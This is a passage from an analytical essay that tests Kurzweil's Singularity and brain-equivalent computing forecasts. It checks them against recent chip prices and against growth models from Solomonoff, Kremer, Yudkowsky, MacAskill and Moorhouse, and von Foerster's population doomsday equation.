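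The count also depends on the kind of work measured, and a total measured in useful work could grow at quite a different speed from one measured in operations. Epoch AI reports that capacity for running AI agents, programs that carry out tasks over many steps, grew 4.6-fold in the same year that 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold. At that rate, agent capacity doubles every five or six months. This work is limited by memory and communication between chips as well as by arithmetic, and memory and communication had improved faster.

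### One brain for $1,000

Kurzweil also forecast when $1,000 would buy the computing capacity of one human brain. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* gave 2019, *The Law of Accelerating Returns* gave 2023, and *The Singularity Is Near* gave about 2020. He assumed that the brain performs 2 × 10^16 calculations per second in the first two and 10^16 in the third. All three dates have passed, so we can check the forecasts.

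Nvidia's B300 was among the most powerful AI chips on sale in 2025. Epoch AI puts its price at $43,000, and Epoch's figures for chips sold and total capacity imply that one B300 equals about 2.5 H100s. That is 5 × 10^15 dense 8-bit operations a second, or about 1.2 × 10^14 per $1,000. The forecast of 10^16 per $1,000 was therefore still about eighty times too high several years after it should have come true.

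Other assumptions change the size of the shortfall but don't eliminate it. With 16-bit numbers, the figure falls to about 6 × 10^13. Google's own chip, the TPU v7, looks cheaper at about $13,000 and gives roughly 3.6 × 10^14 8-bit operations per $1,000, but that price is what Google pays its suppliers, and the result is still nearly thirty times too low. These prices cover only the chips, not the servers and buildings they need. A buyer also can't get a fortieth of a B300, although it is possible to rent one for a short time.

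If computing power per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, $1,000 would buy 10^16 operations a second in the early 2040s, though it may take longer. Epoch AI notes that AI developers have shortened the numbers their chips compute with from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and as a rough rule each halving doubles a chip's speed. Some of the past gains came from this shortening, and there is little or no room left to repeat it.

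The miss matters more for Kurzweil's 2045 date for the Singularity than for the crossover, because the 2045 date requires $1,000 to buy 10^26 calculations per second. That is about 40 doublings from 1.2 × 10^14, which would take until about 2125 at one doubling every 2.5 years. The machine total has recently grown faster than the yearly doubling Kurzweil expected, but mostly because companies have spent much more on it, and there is a limit to how much they can spend.

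### What Kurzweil changed in 2024

In *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil kept his predicted dates of 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the Singularity. He lowered his working estimate of the brain's computing speed from 10^16 to 10^14 operations a second, mainly because neurons fire much less often than he had assumed, perhaps once a second on average rather than 200 times. He cited an AI Impacts estimate, based on the brain's energy supply, of about 0.3 firings a second. He thought the true figure for the whole brain might be as low as 10^13 operations a second.

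The revision is reasonable, since Carlsmith used similarly low firing rates and 10^14 is well inside his range. It is also convenient, because $1,000 worth of a B300 reaches the new target. But Kurzweil's forecast has to be checked against the estimate he used to make it, and by that estimate it failed. If the new estimate is right, he overestimated the computing needed to match a brain and underestimated the price of computing, and the two errors roughly cancel out.

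His multiple changed too. Where the 2005 book had a billionfold, the new one describes adding millions of times the computing power that biology provides, in line with the "millionfold" in its publicity. If we apply the new multiple to the whole human race, using the new brain estimate, the target becomes:

8 × 10^9 brains × 10^14 × 10^6 = 8 × 10^29 operations per second

This is ten million times the machine total of late 2026, or about 23 doublings. At nine months each, they would end in 2044, a year before Kurzweil's date. Reaching the 2005 target of 10^35 would take about 40 doublings, until 2056. The date of 2045 therefore fits recent growth much better with the smaller multiple and the smaller brain estimate than with the original figures. Money is again the problem, because 17 years at the present pace would multiply spending tens of thousands of times unless chips started to improve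 much faster.

### Claims that the moment is near

Some AI industry leaders now speak as if the crossover were close or the Singularity already under way. Elon Musk, who runs the AI developer xAI, told the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that AI would probably be smarter than all of humanity collectively by 2030 or 2031. In 2024 he had predicted 2029. The new date is close to the central estimate in the table, but that estimate is based on hardware, while Musk was talking about intelligence and didn't explain how he would measure it across all of humanity.

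His claim is also more demanding if it refers to a single AI system. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. On Carlsmith's central estimate, this equals 3.4 million human brains, or about 0.04 per cent of humanity. OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold a year, and at that rate it would match all human brains around the middle of 2031. By then, however, the company would need nearly every AI chip in the world, even if the world's stock kept doubling every nine months. One developer's system could therefore match humanity around 2030 only if human brains need less computing than Carlsmith's central estimate or if better software makes up the difference.

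Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* that "the takeoff has started" and that humanity was close to building digital superintelligence, though daily life had changed less than one might expect. His evidence was that AI had begun to help scientists and programmers, including those who develop AI, work faster. He expected the Singularity to happen gradually, with each new wonder soon becoming routine. In January 2026 Musk went further and posted that the world had entered the Singularity.

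Neither statement fits Kurzweil's marker. On the central estimate, AI chips had added about half a per cent to the total thinking capacity of human brains by the end of 2025, and about one per cent by autumn 2026. Even the low estimate gives only a doubling. Altman's claim is easier to defend as a description of the early part of a curve, but a steady exponential has no point at which a takeoff starts. His claim would be true if AI were speeding up the work of improving AI, as he described, but the count of operations can't show whether that is happening.

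## Why would a larger total speed up history?

Greater total thinking capacity would transform history only if it led to faster progress. Kurzweil and others expected it to, because people invent things by thinking. If machines multiplied the amount of thinking, they should also multiply the rate of invention, and some of the inventions would be better machines.

### Finney's inference and Hanson's reply

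In a 1998 exchange with Robin Hanson and others, Hal Finney suggested that computers with methods as good as ours might raise problem-solving ability by about the same factor as they raised total computing power, perhaps eventually billions of times. He was answering Hanson, who had pointed out that progress sped up greatly over a hundred thousand years although human brains ran no faster, while computers became enormously faster in the twentieth century without speeding up progress much. Finney replied that many things affect progress, and that the world might still have too little computing power to make a difference. That is a fair answer, since multiplying a tiny share of all thinking by a thousand hardly changes the total. But it also means the twentieth century offers little evidence that more computing speeds up progress.

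Kurzweil's figures also imply that progress speeds up far more slowly than computing power grows. In his 2001 essay, he held that the pace of technical progress doubles every decade, so that the twenty-first century would contain roughly 20,000 years of progress at the pace of 2000. He also held that computing power per dollar doubles every year. By these figures, computing power per dollar grows about a thousandfold in ten years, while the pace of progress only doubles.

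Hanson then accepted Finney's premise for the sake of argument. He wrote that even if total computing power was what mattered, and even if it kept growing at its present rate, the result would be a doubling perhaps every two years. He wasn't sure that this was fast enough for Vinge. An economy that doubles every two years grows by 41 per cent a year and becomes 32 times larger in a decade, which is very fast by ordinary standards. But in his 1993 essay, which also circulates as *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge expected superhuman minds to create still more intelligent ones "on a still-shorter time scale". A steady doubling time doesn't shorten, so to reach Vinge's scenario, the extra computing power must also speed up the improvement of computers.

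Finney suspected that economic growth might be the wrong measure. Laboratories could produce new ideas much faster than society could absorb them, and he imagined a "social shear" between people who pressed ahead and people who hung back. Hanson answered that economies had always had more ideas than they could use. If Hanson was right, a large increase in new ideas might change daily life much less than Finney's factor suggests.

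### A thousand scientists

Kurzweil used a thought experiment to argue that progress would keep accelerating. He imagined a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than the scientists of 2001 and thinking a thousand times faster. A year would be like a millennium to them, and their inventions would include a way to become even more intelligent. Once they were a million times more intelligent and thought a million times faster, they would make a century of progress in an hour.

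The arithmetic uses only their speed, since a million hours is about 114 years. The first group, a thousand scientists working a thousand times faster, would do as much work as a million ordinary scientists. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, estimate that the world has roughly ten million researchers, so the first group would add the equivalent of only a tenth of the present workforce.

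Kurzweil's example is persuasive because of the scientists' speed and intelligence, which a total does not capture. Some problems have to be solved one step at a time, and a single fast mind will finish them long before a thousand slow minds working in parallel. In a count of calculations per second, however, a thousand people thinking for one year are equivalent to one person thinking for a thousand years. Greater intelligence might also let the scientists solve problems that no number of ordinary people could. The example shows why very fast and very intelligent machines would matter, but Kurzweil assumed the scientists' thousandfold intelligence rather than deriving it from the hardware.

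### Kurzweil's equations

Kurzweil also put the feedback between computers and knowledge into equations. He started from the simple model that he had discussed with Max More, in which V is computing power for a given cost and W is the knowledge of how to build computers:

V = c1W

dW/dt = c2V

The c's are constants, and both quantities grow exponentially. This explains a steady doubling time, but Kurzweil's data showed a falling one. He therefore added N, the amount of money spent on computation, which itself grows exponentially. The rate at which knowledge grows now depends on all the computing that the money buys, N × V:

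N = c3 × e^(c4t)

dW/dt = c2NV = c1c2c3 × e^(c4t) × W

W = W0 × exp[(c1c2c3/c4) × (e^(c4t) − 1)]

This is a double exponential, where W0 is the initial knowledge. The growth rate of knowledge in any year is c1c2N, so it rises in proportion to spending.

Kurzweil made a slip when he first published this model. The 2001 essay ends its derivation with a formula for V that he called a double exponential:

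V = Ca × (Cb^(Cc × t))^(Cd × t)

Raising a power to another power multiplies the exponents, so this equals Ca × Cb^(Cc × Cd × t²). The exponent contains t squared, so the growth rate rises by the same amount each year, rather than by the same percentage as in a true double exponential. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to his 2005 book, has a true double exponential. The slip did not affect his dates, because he took them from a curve fitted to twentieth-century computers, and that curve was a true double exponential in both years.

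The corrected model has the right shape, but it doesn't fit the history of spending. Kurzweil's doubling time fell from three years to one over the twentieth century, so the growth rate tripled. In the model, that happens only if spending triples. The appendix gives the resources available for computation as about $1 trillion a year, so the world would have had to spend roughly $300 billion a year on computation a century earlier, when computing meant mechanical calculators and the tabulating machines of the US census. Actual spending must have risen far more than threefold, so if the model were right, the doubling time would have shrunk far more than it did.

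Kurzweil offered another route to a double exponential that avoids the trouble with spending. He argued that the value of a network with n members is proportional to n × log(n), because each member gains a little when the network grows. If knowledge works the same way, then dW/dt = W + W × ln(W), which leads to a double exponential. However, he seems to have chosen the extra term because it reproduces the trend, so the trend can't confirm it.

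### Adding people to the model

None of these equations has a term for human thought. In the version that includes spending, knowledge grows in proportion to the work of machines alone, so without computers it would not grow at all. But people designed the computers, and Kurzweil estimated that humanity's thinking capacity in 2001 was a million times that of its machines.

The following test comes neither from Kurzweil nor from his critics. It adds the missing term and changes nothing else. Let H be the fixed amount of human thinking and kW the amount of machine thinking, with spending held constant for simplicity:

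dW/dt = c(H + kW)

As long as kW is tiny compared with H, the right-hand side is almost exactly cH, so knowledge grows by about the same amount every year. Growth becomes exponential only when machines' thinking capacity is comparable to people's.

Suppose that machines start with a millionth of the human total and double their capacity in the first year. In the second year they add the same amount again, reaching three times their original capacity. After twenty years they have 21 times their original capacity, whereas doubling every year would have given them a million times. They need almost 700,000 years to catch up with humanity. Rising spending would help them catch up sooner, but computing power per dollar would still grow linearly until they had nearly done so.

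Real computers improved exponentially for a century while machines did a negligible share of the world's thinking, so the quantity of machine thinking can't have driven that improvement. The fit between Kurzweil's curve and the data is therefore not evidence for the feedback in his equations.

Kurzweil's essay argues that more powerful computers give engineers better tools, which let them design the next generation more quickly. This is a good answer, though his equations don't express it. Damien Sullivan had made the same point in the 1998 debate. Engineers use one chip to lay out and simulate a faster one, and Sullivan doubted that people could design the chips of the day without the previous generation, at least not in two years. He thought it misleading to compare total computing with total human thought, because people use most of their brainpower for seeing, hearing, talking and dealing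 with office politics, and very little for designing chips.

If tools make designers more productive, they multiply human effort:

dW/dt = cHW

A fixed number of people can now produce exponential growth, and they could do so even without feedback from computers. Kurzweil called V = c1W conservative because a better circuit or algorithm usually multiplies a computer's speed instead of adding a fixed amount to it. If so, a steady stream of human ideas is enough to make computers improve exponentially.

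Either explanation rescues the historical trend, but neither needs a growing total of thinking capacity. The total matters once machines can do research themselves. If M is the amount of research-relevant thinking that machines do, the equation becomes:

dW/dt = c(H + M)W

The growth rate of knowledge is now proportional to the combined total. Machines make almost no difference while M is a millionth of H. When M equals H, they double the growth rate, and when M is a thousand times H, the rate is about a thousand times what it would be with humans alone. This version gives the crossover an importance it lacks in Kurzweil's equations. It is also stricter about what counts toward M, because a computer that only simulates circuits for an engineer is a tool and adds nothing to M.

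### Solomonoff's infinity point

The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff had built a model of this kind sixteen years before Kurzweil's essay. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, wrote c for the size of the computer science community, including any machines that could do the work of its members. He wrote x for the computing power that a dollar buys and set both to 1 at the start. R is the rate of spending on machine researchers:

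dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

If R is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the entire human community. The constant A is ln(2)/4, or about 0.173, because Solomonoff assumed that human computer scientists alone would double computing power per dollar every four years. When machines equal to the human community join it, c rises to 2 and the doubling time falls to two years. Combining the equations gives:

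dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

Because of the squared term, c reaches infinity at a finite date, which Solomonoff called the "infinity point". It comes after about four and a half years if R is 1, eleven years if R is 0.1, and a little over 21 years if R is 0.01. A hundredfold cut in spending delays it by only 17 years. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations would break down, and did not expect it literally. With R at 0.1, he thought the community would grow at least a hundredfold in the eleven years.

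Solomonoff also estimated a date for the infinity point. He guessed that hardware with the computing power of one brain cost $10 million in 1985 and that the price would fall a thousandfold in forty years. In 2025, ten thousand such machines, which he estimated would match the world's leading computer scientists, would then cost $100 million. Spending $10 million a year would make R equal to 0.1, and the infinity point would come around 2036.

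Solomonoff's hardware forecast was close. His figures imply that the computing power of one brain would cost $10,000. At Epoch AI's price for Nvidia's B300 chip, it costs about $8,600 in chips, using Carlsmith's central estimate of 10^15 operations a second. Investment in AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, far more than Solomonoff imagined. With these numbers in place of his own, his equations would reach infinity within a month. Nothing like that has happened, so cheap hardware alone isn't enough.

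Solomonoff's equations apply only after somebody has built a machine that solves scientific problems about as well as a person. He thought this would first require a general theory of problem solving, which he called the most critical bottleneck and expected would take one to fifty years to develop.

In an afterthought to the essay, Solomonoff argued that a simple total might understate what large machines could do. Two scientists who work separately get about twice as much done as one, but two who communicate well get much more done than that. Human scientists have to communicate mostly in words, whereas the parts of one large machine could share all their information. He therefore expected a machine with n times the capacity to be much more than n times as productive. He gave no evidence for this beyond the comparison with people.

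### More people, more ideas

Solomonoff simply assumed that a larger community makes faster progress. The economist Michael Kremer tested a similar assumption against estimates of world population going back a million years. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, supposed that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many other people there are. An invention costs no more to make when more people use it, so a population twice as large gets twice as many ideas and everybody can benefit from all of them. If A is the level of technology, p the population and g each person's research productivity, then:

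(1/A) × dA/dt = gp

Kremer added Thomas Malthus's assumption that the available technology limits the number of people. Better farming, for example, feeds more people, who then invent more things. Population therefore grows in step with technology:

(1/p) × dp/dt = gp/(1 − α)

Here α measures how much output rises when more people work the same land. The population's percentage growth rate is proportional to its size, so it grows faster than exponentially.

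The long-run record of population growth fits this surprisingly well. World population grew by about 0.04 per cent a year between 10,000 BC and AD 1, 0.07 per cent from then until 1600, and 2 per cent in the 1960s. In Kremer's main estimates, each additional billion people was associated with about half a percentage point more population growth a year. However, the early figures are rough, and two quantities that both rise through history can be correlated without one causing the other.

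Kremer therefore looked for places that had developed separately. At the end of the last ice age, rising seas cut several regions off from one another for about ten thousand years. The larger regions had more people at the start, so they should have advanced faster. The table shows Kremer's figures for around 1500, when Europeans had just begun to reconnect the regions.

| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² |
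|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018–0.074 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0068 | 0 |

Technology followed the same order. The Americas had farming and cities but were behind the Old World, mainland Australians were hunter-gatherers, and Tasmanians lacked mainland tools such as the boomerang and the spear-thrower. The people of Flinders Island had died out thousands of years earlier. Kremer calculated that the four inhabited regions had a 1 in 24 chance of falling into this order by luck. That is suggestive, but a larger region also has more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, and five regions are too few to separate that advantage from the effect of population.

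Kremer's account answers one of Hanson's objections to Finney. Progress could speed up over a hundred thousand years without faster brains because the number of brains kept growing. This is the best historical support for the idea that total thinking capacity matters, but it is indirect. Kremer counted people, who also farm, trade, build and try things out with their hands. Machines that only think might add less to progress than the same number of people would.

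Population growth has slowed since the 1960s, which Kremer attributes to people having fewer children once they become rich enough. Better technology then no longer produces more inventors. If machines can invent, they could restore the link, because a richer society can build more of them. Kremer also considered a variant by the economist Charles Jones in which inventions become relatively harder to make as technology advances. In that variant, steady progress requires a population that keeps growing, so a single increase in the number of minds would speed up progress only temporarily.

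### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse brought the argument up to date in 2025. They do not count calculations per second. They count research effort, which for AI means the number of human researchers, working remotely, who would be needed to make the same contribution. They estimate that human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year and AI research effort by a factor of at least 25:

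2.5 (more computing power to run AI) × 10 (more work from the same computing power) = 25

The factor of ten reflects falling prices. Processing a million tokens (words or pieces of words) with GPT-3.5 cost $20 in late 2022. By early 2025 a better model could do it for about $0.04. Only the factor of 2.5, which is close to the current growth of the world's AI chip capacity, would appear in Kurzweil's total. Most of the growth that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe comes from better software.

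MacAskill and Moorhouse describe AI effort as growing about 600 times faster than human effort. This compares growth of 2,400 per cent a year with 4 per cent, which makes the gap look larger than a comparison of doubling times does. At those rates, AI effort doubles every two and a half months and human effort every 18 years, so AI effort doubles about 80 times as often. That is still enough to speed up growth in the combined total abruptly. When AI effort is 4 per cent of human effort, the total is still growing slowly. A year later the two are about equal and the total has doubled, and in the following year it grows about thirteenfold.

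They then ask how much extra effort would produce a hundred years of technological progress in ten. Their model, which allows for discoveries becoming harder to find and for researchers duplicating work, implies that total research effort would have to grow about 600-fold over the decade, or nearly double every year. They compare this with two scenarios for the ten years after AI matches human researchers.

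| Growth per year | Conservative scenario | Aggressive scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used to train AI | None | 2-fold |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 2.5-fold | 5-fold |
| Computing power used to run AI | 2-fold | 2.5-fold |
| AI research effort | 5-fold | 25-fold |
| AI research effort over the decade | 10^7-fold | 10^14-fold |

Even in the conservative scenario, a ten-million-fold increase in effort makes progress about thirty times faster on average, which gives more than three hundred years of progress in the decade. This is a much weaker claim than Finney's, because he thought problem-solving might rise by about the same factor as computing power. The argument can therefore hold even if progress speeds up by a much smaller factor than effort, as long as effort grows enough.

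MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for further losses because research also needs experiments, equipment and time. They round the required increase up to a thousandfold, then multiply it by ten to get 10,000. Their text then gives the conservative scenario as a ten-billion-fold increase, but their table gives ten million. The mistake doesn't change their conclusion, since ten million is still a thousand times what they need. However, the extra factor of ten is a guess, and their argument depends heavily on whether it is large enough.

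The calculation also assumes that AI will be able to do almost all the mental work of research. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this is likely within two decades if nobody deliberately slows development. They also assume that companies will use a significant fraction of their AI for research. If AI remained a tool that only made human researchers somewhat more productive, its effort could not simply be added to theirs, and the steep growth rates in the table would not apply to the total.

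To show what such a decade would be like, MacAskill and Moorhouse compress the century after 1925 into ten years. In their version, about 200 days separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first test of an atomic bomb. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. People would still think and learn at their normal speed, and parliaments and courts would keep their usual timetables. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to a century in which technology advances at its normal pace but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. People who had not merged with machines could lose control of events once progress was about ten times as fast as it is today, long before anyone made a century of progress in an hour.

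## Would the rise be a sudden jump?

If machines speed up progress tenfold, it matters a great deal whether people have thirty years to adjust or three. Futurists who expected a jump expected different kinds. It could be an upward bend in the smoothly growing total of human and machine thinking capacity, which can happen when the machine part overtakes the human part. It could also be growth along a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date. Kurzweil mostly expected a smooth rise that would look like a break to people living through it.

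### A bend in the total

The growth of a total can speed up sharply within a few years even if each part's growth rate stays constant. The table assumes that human capacity stays at 10^26 calculations per second, while machine capacity starts at 10^20 and doubles every year. Kurzweil assumed the same millionfold gap in 2001. The figures are calculated from these assumptions and are not a forecast.

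| Year | Machine total (cps) | Combined total (start = 1) | Machine share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^20 | 1 | 0.0001% |
| 10 | 1.0 × 10^23 | 1.001 | 0.1% |
| 17 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 1.13 | 12% |
| 20 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 2.05 | 51% |
| 23 | 8.4 × 10^26 | 9.4 | 89% |
| 30 | 1.1 × 10^29 | about 1,000 | 99.9% |

The combined total barely changes in the first ten years. It has doubled after twenty years and is about a thousand times its starting size after thirty. The last column, the machines' share of the total, also shows how much the total will grow over the following year, because only the machines grow and they double each year. That growth is 0.1 per cent in year 10, 51 per cent in year 20 and nearly 100 per cent in year 30.

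Most of the change happens while the machine share climbs from 10 to 90 per cent. At 10 per cent, machines have a ninth of human capacity, and at 90 per cent they have nine times human capacity:

9 ÷ (1/9) = 81

log2(81) = 6.3 doublings

With yearly doubling, that takes a little over six years. A higher brain estimate would delay the bend but not lengthen it.

Six years is fast for a change of this size, but machine capacity grows by 100 per cent a year before, during and after the bend, and the total never grows faster than that. The total's growth rate nearly doubles every year at first, then levels off at the machines' rate. A forecaster who watched only the total could easily extend the early trend and wrongly expect the growth rate to rise without limit.

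### Growth that reaches infinity

Hyperbolic growth is different in kind. Suppose that knowledge W grows in proportion to its own square:

dW/dt = W²

W = W0 / (1 − W0 × t)

The bottom of the fraction falls to zero when t = 1/W0, so W becomes infinite at that time. For example, if W starts at 1 and we measure time in decades, W takes half a decade to reach 2, then another quarter of a decade to reach 4 and another eighth to reach 8. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many of them fit into a single decade.

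In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, Kurzweil noted that W reaches infinity in a finite time whenever its growth rate is proportional to W raised to a power greater than one. Even if the power is only slightly above one, each doubling is shorter than the last by a constant factor, so all the doublings together take a finite time. The double exponential he preferred also has shrinking doubling times, but they shrink more slowly, roughly as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Their sum has no limit, so the curve never reaches infinity.

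Kurzweil rejected hyperbolic growth because he found infinite knowledge hard to imagine when matter and energy seem to be finite, and because he thought the historical data matched a double exponential. The first reason rules out infinite knowledge, but growth could still follow a hyperbola a long way before matter or energy ran short.

The second reason is weaker than it looks, because Kurzweil's three doubling times fit a hyperbola nearly as well as a double exponential. He reported that computing power per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by about 2000. In hyperbolic growth, the doubling time shrinks by an equal amount each year until it reaches zero. A straight line from three years in 1930 to one year in 2000 passes close to his figure of two years for 1950 to 1966, and reaches zero in 2035. Neither the hyperbola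 nor the double exponential has held up, because the doubling time has since lengthened to about two and a half years.

Kurzweil's rule was that the pace of progress doubles every decade. Under that rule, successive portions of progress, each worth twenty years at the pace of 2000, take about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years. The second interval is about half the first, so it is easy to assume that the intervals keep halving, but the later ones shrink too slowly to add up to a finite total. The historian Michael Bess, in *Appendix L*, took Kurzweil to be claiming that progress would double in fourteen years, then again in seven, "and so on", and found the result absurd. If the intervals kept halving, they would add up to 28 years, and progress would then be infinite.

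### Researchers who speed themselves up

Yudkowsky gave the simplest reason to expect hyperbolic growth. In *Sites*, a message from November 1996, Yudkowsky (1996) announced the web page *Staring into the Singularity*, which he revised for several years. In the May 2001 version, *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5*, he asks what happens to the doubling of computer speed once "computer-based AIs are doing the research".

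Papworth (2005), in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, reproduces his answer. Computing speed doubles every two years, and Yudkowsky took this to mean two years of work, as the researchers themselves experience it. AI researchers run on the computers they improve. Two years after they match human researchers, they have doubled the speed of computers and so their own speed. They now get through two years of work in one calendar year, at the end of which they double their speed again. The next doubling takes six months, and the one after that three:

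2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

Yudkowsky calculated that computers would match the brain's raw processing power in 2021, which would put the end of the series in 2025. The series never began, because no AI could completely replace human researchers. Yudkowsky later called everything he had written up to 2002 "completely obsolete" on his website.

The scenario also assumes that designing a better computer takes nothing but thought. In *Comments on Vinge's Singularity*, one of the people who responded to Vinge objected that "every singularity can be made non-singular by a simple resistive term", meaning that nothing works perfectly and something always gets in the way. A small change to Yudkowsky's numbers shows how this works. Suppose that each doubling needs three months of building and testing that faster thinking cannot shorten. The first doubling then takes 21 months of thought and three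 of building, and only the thinking time halves:

24 months, 13.5 months, 8.3 months, 5.6 months, 4.3 months, …

The intervals between doublings approach three months, so growth becomes exponential and no longer reaches infinity in a finite time. But the first ten doublings, which make the researchers about a thousand times faster, take only six years instead of four. This is a good answer to anyone who expects an infinity, but it does much less to reassure people worried about a very fast rise, unless the physical work takes years rather than months.

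Yudkowsky's starting figure, a two-year doubling time, is also uncertain because human engineers achieved it while their own computers were improving. Nobody knows how fast chips would have improved if only the engineers' thinking, or only their tools, had changed. He later asked in *Sustained Strong Recursion* how much the next generation of chips would be delayed if Intel's engineers had to work on computers from 1998, and how much they would gain from computers sent back from 2018 in sealed boxes. He said he couldn't answer either question, but he rejected the view that the old computers would slow progress to its 1998 pace. If he was right, engineers depend less on the speed of their computers than a simple feedback model implies.

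### Doomsday in November 2026

World population offers a real test of a curve that reaches infinity, because the date has almost arrived. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published an article in *Science* entitled "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". They argued that people differ from fruit flies in a bottle because people communicate and cooperate. A larger population might therefore be better at overcoming natural hazards, and so grow faster. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, gives their model as:

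dN/dt = a × N^(1 + k)

Here N is the number of people and a is a constant. Von Foerster and his colleagues fitted the model to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. The best value of k was about 1, which makes this almost the same equation as dW/dt = W². In year t, the population is:

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

*Globalization and Mathematical Modeling of Global Evolution*, a later study, describes the equation's fit as extremely accurate over the whole period. Von Foerster and his colleagues calculated that Charlemagne could have used the equation to predict doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They put their own margin at about ten years. These margins show how precisely the data fix the date if the equation continues to hold, but they don't account for the possibility that it won't.

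| Year | Equation (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 |
| Early October 2026 | about 1,700 | 8.3 |

For more than thirty years the forecast seemed to be coming true. Umpleby lists a 1987 article headed "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and Willms found the population still ahead of the forecast in 1994, halfway to the predicted doomsday. *End of the world in 2026?* dates the departure from the forecast to around 2000.

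The curve's failure was visible much earlier in the growth rate. On this curve, the rate has to keep rising, from about 1.5 per cent a year in 1960 to 3 per cent in 1994 and 14 per cent in 2020. Actual growth peaked at about 2 per cent in the 1960s and then fell. Alexander (2019) explains in *1960* that more technology had stopped producing more people. The population stayed above the equation's prediction for another three decades only because it had started above it and the gap took time to close. This would not have surprised von Foerster. According to Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960), he didn't really believe in an infinite population, and used the equation to draw attention to how fast the real one was growing.

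Even while the mechanism held, past population data did not determine when, or whether, the population curve would reach infinity. One curve reaches it in 2026, but *End of the world in 2026?* finds that a curve with a slightly different exponent, which reaches infinity near 2100, also fits reasonably well. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, the physicist Theodore Modis (2012) fitted two thousand years of population to a curve that starts out like an exponential and then flattens. That curve never reaches infinity and levels off at 1.75 trillion people around the year 2700.

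The same check works for computers. If the machine total were growing hyperbolically, its growth rate would be rising. Epoch AI's newest fit gives slower growth than its earlier one, so the latest figures show no sign that the doubling time is shrinking toward zero.

### A break that only onlookers see

In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil described the Singularity as the nearly vertical part of an exponential curve, where technology appears to grow at infinite speed. He added that growth rates stay finite and that mathematically "there is no discontinuity, no rupture". The break exists only from "our currently limited perspective", and he stressed "currently" because he expected people to become much more intelligent as they merged with their machines. Whether the rise looks like a jump would therefore depend on the observer.

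Kurzweil illustrated this with the story of the inventor of chess, who asks the emperor of China for one grain of rice on the first square of the board, two on the second, four on the third and so on. Halfway through the board, the emperor owes about four billion grains, the crop of one large field. By the last square he owes 18 million trillion, and growing them would take rice fields covering twice the surface of the Earth. Kurzweil counted slightly more than 32 doublings in computer performance since the Second World War, and concluded that the world was just starting the second half of the board.

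Like Kurzweil's lily pads, the chessboard story shows how exponential growth takes people by surprise. But the halfway point matters only because the board has 64 squares, and nobody knows how many times computing power will double. Each square also holds one more grain than all the earlier squares combined, so whichever square the emperor stops at seems to be the one where the growth got out of hand.

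Kurzweil's "knee of the curve" moves in the same way. If a quantity doubles every year for thirty years, and the graph is just tall enough to hold it, the line reaches only 3 per cent of the graph's height in year 25, so it seems to run flat and then shoot up. If the graph is extended to sixty years, the line looks flat until year 55, and the old knee is now in the part that looks flat. Modis points out that the line is straight and has no knee on a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies the quantity by the same factor.

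Kurzweil's example of the Internet is better than his chessboard. In the 1980s the network grew from 20,000 to 80,000 nodes in two years, and the general public didn't notice. A decade later it grew from 20 million to 80 million in two years, and the effect was conspicuous. The growth rate was the same, but the number of nodes had become large compared with the number of people. An exponential can therefore have a real turning point relative to a fixed quantity. For total thinking capacity, that quantity is the capacity of human brains, and the bend at the crossover stays in the same year however the graph is drawn. Kurzweil's knee is therefore a real feature of the combined total, although it is an illusion for computing power alone.

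Onlookers could also see a jump if a smooth rise in hardware carried AI past a threshold of ability. This would fit Vinge's definition of the Singularity better than Kurzweil's. In a comment published with Modis's chapter, Vinge wrote that the critical question is what level of computation and software is enough to produce superhuman intelligence. Computers just below and just above that level might differ little in speed.

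### Are great events coming faster?

Kurzweil also used a much longer history to argue for an accelerating rise. An early chart in *The Singularity Is Near* plots major turning points of the past, from the origin of the Milky Way to the Internet, and shows them coming at ever shorter intervals. The data came from Modis, who had gathered 302 milestones from various timelines and grouped them into 28 clusters.

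Modis had criticized Kurzweil's lack of rigour as early as 2005, in *The Singularity Myth*, but he also acknowledged faults in his own data. Only twelve of his fifteen timelines were independent. A Nobel laureate had sent him one without dates, and Modis added the dates himself. Another consisted of his own guesses, and one source was a biology professor's class assignment he had found on the Internet. Only one timeline with its own dates, Carl Sagan's "Cosmic Calendar", covered the whole period.

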